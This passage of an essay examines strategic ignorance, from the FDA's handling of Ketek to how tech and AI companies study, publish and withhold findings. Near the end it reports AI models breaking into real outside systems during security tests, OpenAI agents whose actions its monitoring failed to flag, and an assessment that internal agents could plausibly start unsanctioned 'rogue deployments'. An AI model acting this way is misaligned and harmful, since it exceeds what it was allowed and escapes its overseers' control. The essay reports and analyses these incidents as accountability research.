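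The first argument answers the charge that the FDA approved Ketek on false data, but not the charge that it misled its advisers. Secrecy about a criminal investigation is often legitimate, but the agency could have postponed the meeting, as several of its officials later acknowledged. Some staff said that removing the suspect data would have prompted the advisers to ask questions. The emails therefore prove that the agency concealed information from its advisers, whatever the motive, but they don't establish why nobody pursued the task force.

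### The knowledge alibi

*The logic of strategic ignorance* (McGoey, 2012) uses Ketek to argue that ignorance can be an asset to an organisation. It can help people deny liability after a crisis, obtain resources and claim expertise when outcomes are unpredictable. In drug regulation, McGoey writes, doctors, regulators and manufacturers often compete over who can claim to know least about a drug's safety and efficacy.

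Others besides the company claimed ignorance in the hearings and interviews on Ketek. The head of the FDA's inspection division said she had never heard that the criminal investigators suspected Aventis of wrongdoing. The head of the ethics board involved in the trial did not recall speaking to Cisneros, according to CenterWatch's *Ketek Hearing Winners and Losers*. Any of these people may have been telling the truth. McGoey's argument doesn't depend on whether they were, because sincere ignorance can protect someone just as well as feigned ignorance.

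People use a knowledge alibi when they defend their own ignorance by pointing out that better-placed experts didn't know either. Ribbonfarm's *Cooperative Ignorance* (2015) quotes McGoey's reasoning: "If the experts didn't know it, nobody could." Experts who should have known but didn't are therefore especially useful to people making this defence. In the same article, McGoey discusses the French bank Société Générale, whose senior managers gained more after a scandal by insisting that nobody could have detected it than they would have by claiming they had foreseen it.

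The FDA's advisers could have provided an alibi of this kind. In December 2006, an FDA director recalled that the advisers had judged Ketek safe and effective in 2003, largely on the data from Study 3014. Anyone who cited that vote in the drug's favour was citing experts whom the agency had kept uninformed. Investigators who are told that experts didn't know something should therefore ask who controlled the information those experts received.

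McGoey also uses the idea of negative knowledge, an awareness of what it would be harmful or pointless to learn. People can't deliberately avoid a fact without some idea of where they would find it, and that idea may show in what they write. The office director's email about what would be "productive" is one example, though he could also have meant that the meeting was short.

### The Unknowers

In *The Unknowers: How Strategic Ignorance Rules the World* (2019), McGoey extends the argument from drug regulation to politics and economics. She includes both ignorance that people exploit to avoid blame for the past and ignorance that they create to win support for future plans. According to *Oracles, ignorance and expertise*, a review of the book, she distinguishes strategic ignorance from secrecy because secrecy hides a problem, while strategic ignorance gives people reasons to think there is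 no problem and no need to investigate.

The book returns to the phone-hacking scandal, in which a British regulator learned of illegal activity by journalists at the *News of the World* but lacked the money and staff to take on so large a company. According to the review, McGoey argues that the regulator chose not to investigate the most serious allegations in order to survive as an organisation. Its decision is a stronger example of avoidance than Murdoch's denial, because the regulator knew where to look and had a reason to avoid looking.

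The doctrine of wilful blindness covers some cases of this kind. American judges explain it to jurors in the "ostrich instruction", a name that dates to the 1860s, according to the book's abstract. Bovensiepen and Pelkmans (2020), in *Dynamics of wilful blindness*, discuss a well-known 1976 case, *United States v. Jewell*. Jewell had agreed, for a large payment, to drive a car from Mexico into the United States, and said he hadn't known that there were 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. The court ruled that "deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are equally culpable". Carelessness is not enough, because a defendant must have been aware of a high probability that the fact was true.

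McGoey argues that powerful people usually escape this doctrine. In New Humanist she describes the convictions of executives at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, as a fairly isolated case. Jurors convicted them although their direct role in the fraud was unclear. She also says that American courts increasingly excuse ignorance of the law in complex tax and financial cases. Prosecutions may be few because executives successfully avoid knowledge, but also because prosecutors lack money or because many executives really didn't suspect anything. The doctrine is also easier to apply to a lone driver than to an agency. In the Ketek case, the investigator who suspected Aventis had no power to order inspections, and the managers who could have supported inspections said they didn't know what he expected them to do.

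McGoey uses the halted BAE Systems inquiry to illustrate how micro-ignorance feeds macro-ignorance. Blair's pressure on the attorney general, a single act, helped sustain a macro-ignorance, the belief that Western governments are less corrupt than those of developing countries. That belief in turn makes the next inquiry seem less necessary. McGoey says that Western governments are just as corrupt and merely hide it better. This goes well beyond what one halted inquiry can support, because evidence that a government hides corruption well doesn't show how much corruption there is.

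McGoey's largest example is the "free market", a phrase she argues hides how far Britain and the United States grew rich through protectionism and other state intervention, often at the expense of exploited workers. She also thinks that later writers have read Adam Smith selectively. In *Power, Ignorance and the New Philanthropic Enlightenment*, she points out that Smith supported free trade but wanted the state to limit interest rates to protect debtors. The history may be right, but "ignorance" is an awkward label for it. McGoey herself calls the role of the state widely known yet oddly ignored, so her complaint is that economists give a known fact too little weight.

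Ignorance can also serve people with less power. They can challenge a dominant group's authority by exposing what it does not know or refuses to acknowledge, which McGoey calls the "Lorde principle" after the writer Audre Lorde. Opponents of slavery and apartheid did this when they attacked the assumptions behind those systems. The principle is a way of contesting what McGoey calls "oracular power", the ability to settle what counts as known. Before the Grenfell Tower fire in London, tenants knew of dangers in their building, but the public gave more weight to the experts.

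Her later writing puts less emphasis on individual decisions. McGoey (2024), in *Hierarchies of White Advantage and Reciprist Epistemology*, describes ignorance as a source of power in itself and lists newer terms such as "elite ignorance", "hostile ignorance" and "male ignorance". Several of these terms classify ignorance by the group that has it. A critic can use them without identifying anyone who chose not to know, which makes the theory broader but harder to test.

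### What would count against it

McGoey accepts that the most successful cases of strategic ignorance may never come to light, so a lack of evidence can't refute her general claim. A claim about one institution is easier to test. It would be weaker if the institution handled welcome and unwelcome news the same way, funded further investigation when it could have stopped, or lost more from ignorance than it gained.

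The evidence that the FDA deliberately avoided learning about problems with Ketek is mixed. The agency inspected more sites than usual, refused to rely on the study and took almost 15 months after the advisers' vote to approve the drug, which it probably would not have done if it were determined not to know. A government inspector general also found in 2007 that the FDA could not identify all ongoing clinical trials and did not track inspections consistently. Poor follow-up was therefore normal there, which makes a special plan for Ketek less likely. According to Health Care Renewal, however, FDA criminal investigator Robert West testified that senior officials had blocked his request in 2002 to examine what Aventis knew, though he did not know which officials. If his account is accurate, it is the best evidence of avoidance in the case.

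Alvesson, Einola and Schaefer (2022), in *Dynamics of wilful ignorance in organizations*, explain such failures without assuming a plan from the top. In their account, staff follow routines, keep to their own jobs and avoid questions that might make work harder or damage their careers. They reject the idea that an organisation is a single actor with one intention. They also distinguish how much someone wants to avoid knowing from how hard it is to find out. Before the 2008 crisis, a new trader selling complex mortgage securities might have struggled to understand them, while a senior partner could have understood them easily but had more reason not to try.

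This fits the passing of responsibility at the FDA very well. But Alvesson and colleagues' argument is conceptual, drawn partly from their own working lives, and they do not test it against McGoey's. They also exclude fraud and deception, including the tobacco campaign. They and McGoey mostly explain different cases, and they disagree about which kind is more common.

Bovensiepen and Pelkmans treat wilful blindness as a spectrum from calculated strategy to habit, along which people can move. They complain that anthropologists tend to assume that governments and companies act deliberately, but explain ordinary people's ignorance by its social setting. The criticism is fair, since officials have social settings too. They accept that strategy exists but argue that it often operates within habits that nobody planned. In one study they cite, sustainability managers at oil companies worried about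 their grandchildren's future but came to accept short-term market demands as realistic.

McGoey's theory already allows for much of this. She told New Humanist that there is no "secret cabal" of unknowers, and macro-ignorance can build up without anyone intending it. *Oracles, ignorance and expertise* credits her with showing that the FDA's failures over antidepressants did not necessarily come from malice. But it objects that the book blurs intentional and unintentional ignorance, and that words such as "elite" are too vague for the networks she describes. Mae Shaw is more sympathetic in *Linsey, McGoey, (2019) The Unknowers*, agreeing that people's failure to see through the official story of philanthropy is no accident, because of how others manage what they know.

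The reviewer's objection seems right. Almost any ignorance in a large organisation will count as "strategic" if the word means only that the ignorance benefits someone, but macro-ignorance often won't count if it means that somebody chose it. A possible middle position is to call ignorance strategic when an organisation rewards people who leave problems alone and penalises those who raise them. David Ross, Ketek's primary reviewer at the FDA, said that managers had pressed him to soften his review. The commissioner reportedly told him and another critic to keep disagreements "inside the locker room", and warned that anyone who spoke outside would be "traded from the team". Under such pressure, staff can learn what not to ask without anyone planning the ignorance that results. Researchers could test this by comparing the careers of people who raised problems with those of colleagues who knew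 the same facts and kept quiet.

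## Technology and AI companies: what they study, publish and withhold

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, employs researchers to study how its products affect users. Some of their work has reached the public through leaks, testimony and lawsuits, so outsiders can compare it with what the company said publicly, much as historians did with the tobacco papers.

### Meta's internal research

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), gave internal documents to *The Wall Street Journal* and to Congress. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, and that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, girls who were struggling were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it hurt. Meta had kept an unwelcome finding to itself,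 which is a kind of concealment. But a survey of what girls believed about Instagram is much weaker evidence of harm than the tobacco companies had in their files.

In September 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that four current and former employees had given Congress documents about Meta's virtual reality products. They alleged that after Haugen's leak, company lawyers began screening research on sensitive subjects, including children. Researchers could involve a lawyer, so that legal privilege would cover their messages, or describe their findings more vaguely. Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher who also testified to a Senate subcommittee, said a manager had made him delete a recording in which a German teenager described adults sexually propositioning his younger brother. Meta replied that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's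 consent. It also said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in virtual reality since 2022, including some on youth safety.

If the employees are right about the lawyers, their account is some of the best evidence of avoidance at any technology company, because it describes instructions and not just a missing study. The number of studies Meta approved doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't show which ones the company rejected or discouraged.

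A third case combines concealment with avoidance. In November 2025 Reuters reported on filings by American school districts suing Meta and other social media companies. According to the filings, Meta ran a study in 2020 called Project Mercury with the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta ended the work and did not publish it. One employee compared this to tobacco companies "knowing cigs were bad and then keeping that info to themselves". Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Staff had suggested at the time that news coverage of social media had influenced the participants.

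That objection is reasonable, because the participants knew they had given up Facebook, and anyone who had read that it was harmful might have expected to feel better. But a company that wanted to know the answer could have designed a better study. The plaintiffs also chose which messages to quote, so the filings are strong evidence that some staff believed the result but weaker evidence of why executives stopped the research.

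### Money in universities

Most technology companies' internal papers are still private, so critics have often studied the companies' funding of academics, which is easier to trace. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) examined how far large technology companies fund the academics who study them. They listed the tenure-track computer science researchers at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, then searched their websites and CVs for grants or student funding from 14 companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI, and for past jobs at those companies. The percentages below leave out researchers whose history Abdalla and Abdalla could not establish.

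| Researchers | Funded directly as faculty | Any financial tie, including past jobs |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Work on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Published on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 97% figure counts even a single internship years earlier as a tie. It also depends on who posts a full CV, and would fall to 65% if everyone with an unknown history had no ties. The companies funded AI ethics researchers at the same rate as other AI researchers, which suggests they were paying for AI research in general rather than singling out potential critics. Abdalla and Abdalla also found that 10 of 17 opinion pieces on AI's social effects in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with a financial tie to these companies.

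Abdalla and Abdalla's study shows a widespread conflict of interest as of 2020. It did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded researchers, so it can't show that the money changed what anyone wrote. The two researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove intent without internal documents like those of the tobacco companies. Their better evidence of influence is a set of leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in papers on certain topics. This is closer to ordinary public relations than to manufactured doubt, unless the tone was meant to hide something the scientists had found.

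### Demanding more evidence

Tobacco companies spent years asking for more research, and some critics now hear the same request in debates about AI. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding a high standard of proof can prevent governments from ever getting that proof. Companies choose what to disclose, and some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. A government that waits for strong evidence will therefore neglect whatever companies have not studied or not revealed.

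Casper and colleagues answer by distinguishing *substantive* rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from *process* rules, which limit how they go about it, as nutrition labels do for food. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 goals, most of which require companies to document things such as risk assessments by the developer and by independent evaluators, incidents, and the computing power used. Others would protect whistleblowers or let courts compare a defendant's safety records with those of its peers. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union fully met nine of the 15 goals and the United States met one, and no country they examined provided for the court comparison.

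Casper and colleagues illustrate the parallel by asking readers to guess which of three quotations comes from the AI debate. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a climate sceptic in 1990 and one from members of Congress who opposed a Californian AI bill in 2024. The quotations sound alike, but the same statement can be evasive in one case and accurate in another. The doctor was speaking a year after the Surgeon General's report, when the evidence on lung cancer was strong, while the members of Congress were writing about mass-casualty harms that nobody had observed.

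There is also a serious case for waiting. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of catastrophic risk from AI are a poor basis for policy because there is no past data to check them against. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in technology companies, wants regulators to first establish what risks AI adds to those of existing software. Rules written too early may also rely on the wrong measures. Some proposals apply only to systems whose cost or computing power exceeds a threshold, and Casper and colleagues concede that both can be poor proxies for danger. They call the downside of requiring such systems to register "practically negligible". That is plausible for registration alone, but harder to believe of all 15 goals together, especially for small developers.

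One way to judge whether people sincerely want more evidence is to check whether they support measures that would produce it. The tobacco companies' decoy research would fail this test, but *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an article by 17 researchers, does fairly well. Casper and colleagues criticise it for vague milestones and for not disclosing five authors' industry affiliations. They acknowledge in a footnote that it calls for a registry, testing and incident reporting, though without giving regulators a specific role.

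### Silence inside the laboratories

Rules about documents work only if staff write down what they find, and some evidence suggests that they hold back. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once. Fear of being blacklisted in the industry was cited as a reason by 42%, and fear of losing equity by 40%.

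The survey's headline figure is less alarming than it looks, because the question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy. A worker who once let an inflated sales claim pass would count. The survey also has no comparison group, and staff in most industries sometimes stay quiet in meetings. The reasons workers gave for staying quiet are more useful, because much of an AI worker's pay can be in shares that lose value if the company does.

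Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, resigned in October 2026 in protest at the company's military work. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stressed that she objected to current contracts and was not acting on speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind*, she told the BBC that she was in principle barred from criticising Google for life and had decided to ignore the restriction. Colleagues in Britain then checked their own contracts and found similar clauses.

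Dozens of Google employees joined an internal discussion, and some compared the clause to Orwell's *1984*, according to Wilkins's *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (2026), which cites a *Washington Post* investigation. Staff have petitioned managers to remove the clause. Google told the *Post* that it did not plan to enforce it against former employees and had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety", according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. The company has removed the lifetime ban from new contracts but left it in old ones. One employee responded that if the clause isn't enforceable, its purpose must be to intimidate people.

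Google's position is odd, because if it never means to use the clause, it would lose little by deleting it. British law protects some whistleblowers, even after they leave, but staff can't be sure in advance whether a particular criticism qualifies. The evidence shows that the clause could discourage disclosures, but not that Google has concealed a known harm, because the staff have not publicly identified a finding that it is hiding.

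Google has also decided to move its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs division. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team will lose access, independence and the ability to detect threats. These are still predictions, but if they came true, people responsible for safety would know less about the systems they assess, whether or not anyone intended that.

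### Reasons not to test

A company can avoid these problems with leaks and staff by never producing the finding. Casper and colleagues quote published legal advice that warns companies that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help a plaintiff. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, an American case that Ford lost over the design of its Pinto, as a precedent for using a company's internal discussion of a risk against it in court.

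Some invented figures show how strong the incentive not to test can be. Suppose a product has a one in five chance of being harmful. A test costs $1 million, fixing a harmful product costs $50 million, and injured users would win $100 million if they could prove their case. If nobody has tested the product, they have only a 10% chance of proving it. If the company doesn't test, it therefore expects to lose 0.2 × 0.1 × $100 million, or $2 million. If it tests and fixes any fault, it expects to spend $1 million plus 0.2 × $50 million, or $11 million, which is $9 million more.

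Wilful blindness, the criminal law's usual answer to deliberate ignorance, is little help here because it requires awareness that harm is highly probable, and this company thinks its product is probably safe. Two legal scholars writing about toxic chemicals proposed changing the incentive instead. Wendy Wagner, in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), argued that if a manufacturer has not done basic safety tests, courts should presume that its product caused any plausible injury unless the company proves otherwise. If that raised the users' chance of winning to 60%, the expected loss from not testing would be $12 million and testing would be worthwhile. Margaret Berger, in *Eliminating General Causation* (1997), went further and proposed holding companies liable for failing to develop and share important information about risks, without requiring plaintiffs to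 prove that the product can cause the disease.

Both ideas are harder to apply to AI. AI evaluators haven't yet agreed on what a basic test should include, as toxicologists broadly have for chemicals, and injuries often occur through someone else's misuse of a developer's model. Letting courts compare a developer's records with those of its peers would partly make up for the lack of an agreed test, unless all the peers avoided the same test.

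Several AI companies have also given themselves an incentive not to learn how dangerous their models are, by publishing policies that commit them to stronger safeguards once the models reach a certain level of danger. A test result can therefore be expensive even if nobody sues. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has one such threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The independent evaluator METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion on this risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff, and METR thought the sample size, framing and questions made it poor evidence. One would expect weak evidence for a convenient conclusion from a company that preferred not to know, but also from one attempting a difficult measurement in a hurry.

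Later events favour the second explanation, though not decisively. Anthropic gave METR internal data for an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration*, which METR published in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models rather than on progress it had observed. A company has less to gain from skipping a test when the threshold applies to expected progress, because it will have expectations whether or not it runs the test.

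### What AI companies disclose

Outside readers can see the conclusion of METR's assessment but can't check most of the reasoning behind it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

The troubling conclusion is public and an independent group has seen the evidence, so this differs from the tobacco industry's concealment. If the redacted details would speed up a dangerous race, withholding them may even be virtuous ignorance. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep its methods from competitors, and the redaction would look the same either way. One safeguard is for the outside evaluator to judge the redactions too. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including what Anthropic took out of the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated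 R&D" section*, by contrast, did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence, although the February report relied on it substantially.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to private information about how the companies used them, for a study described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running on their own without human knowledge. No tobacco company of the 1950s gave independent scientists access to its laboratories and let them publish a comparable conclusion.

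Companies also publish damaging findings about themselves. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, it judged that the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, the report showed that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to flag the agents' actions.

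These admissions count against a general charge of concealment, but they have limits. Hugging Face also disclosed the attack, so OpenAI had less choice than it might seem. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that the tests laboratories publish before a release may not represent how they use the models internally, where safeguards are sometimes off. Both companies have acknowledged that safeguards were off during these incidents. There can be a good reason to turn them off, because evaluators who want to measure a dangerous ability have to let the model use it. But a published safety test can then be accurate and still leave readers ignorant of the riskier internal setting.

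Senior people at these companies also warn the public about AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote a September 2026 paper, led by Chan, on the danger that AI could rapidly speed up its own development. Tobacco companies, by contrast, publicly maintained that nobody had proved any danger. But a company whose leaders warn about the future can still stay silent about what it is doing now, and Liguori's complaint was about work that Google was already doing.

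### How far the tobacco comparison goes

The comparison between tobacco and technology companies is most convincing on method. Both have paid for academic research, involved lawyers in sensitive studies, and had reason to ask for more evidence before regulation. It is least convincing on what the companies knew, because the filings against Meta allege private knowledge similar to what Kessler found at the tobacco companies, but only about a single week-long study. Nobody has produced comparable documents from an AI company, though no court has forced one to publish its archive.

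Abdalla and Abdalla add that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that it is much easier to point to a smoker's death than to show that an algorithm has damaged a democracy. They admit using the tobacco comparison partly because disgust at tobacco money makes academics look harder at their own funding. That may be persuasive, but it is a reason for caution about the parallel, since readers may judge technology companies as they judge tobacco companies, as well as asking the same questions about them.

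AI companies are also harder to check than tobacco companies were. Epidemiologists could study smokers without a tobacco company's permission, which is why the industry needed a campaign to dispute what they found. Researchers can't examine an unreleased AI model unless its developer gives them access. Bengio and Stix (2025), in *When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us*, argue for a similar reason that AI development behind closed doors is a serious threat to society. A company that can keep outsiders ignorant by refusing them access has little need to manufacture doubt.
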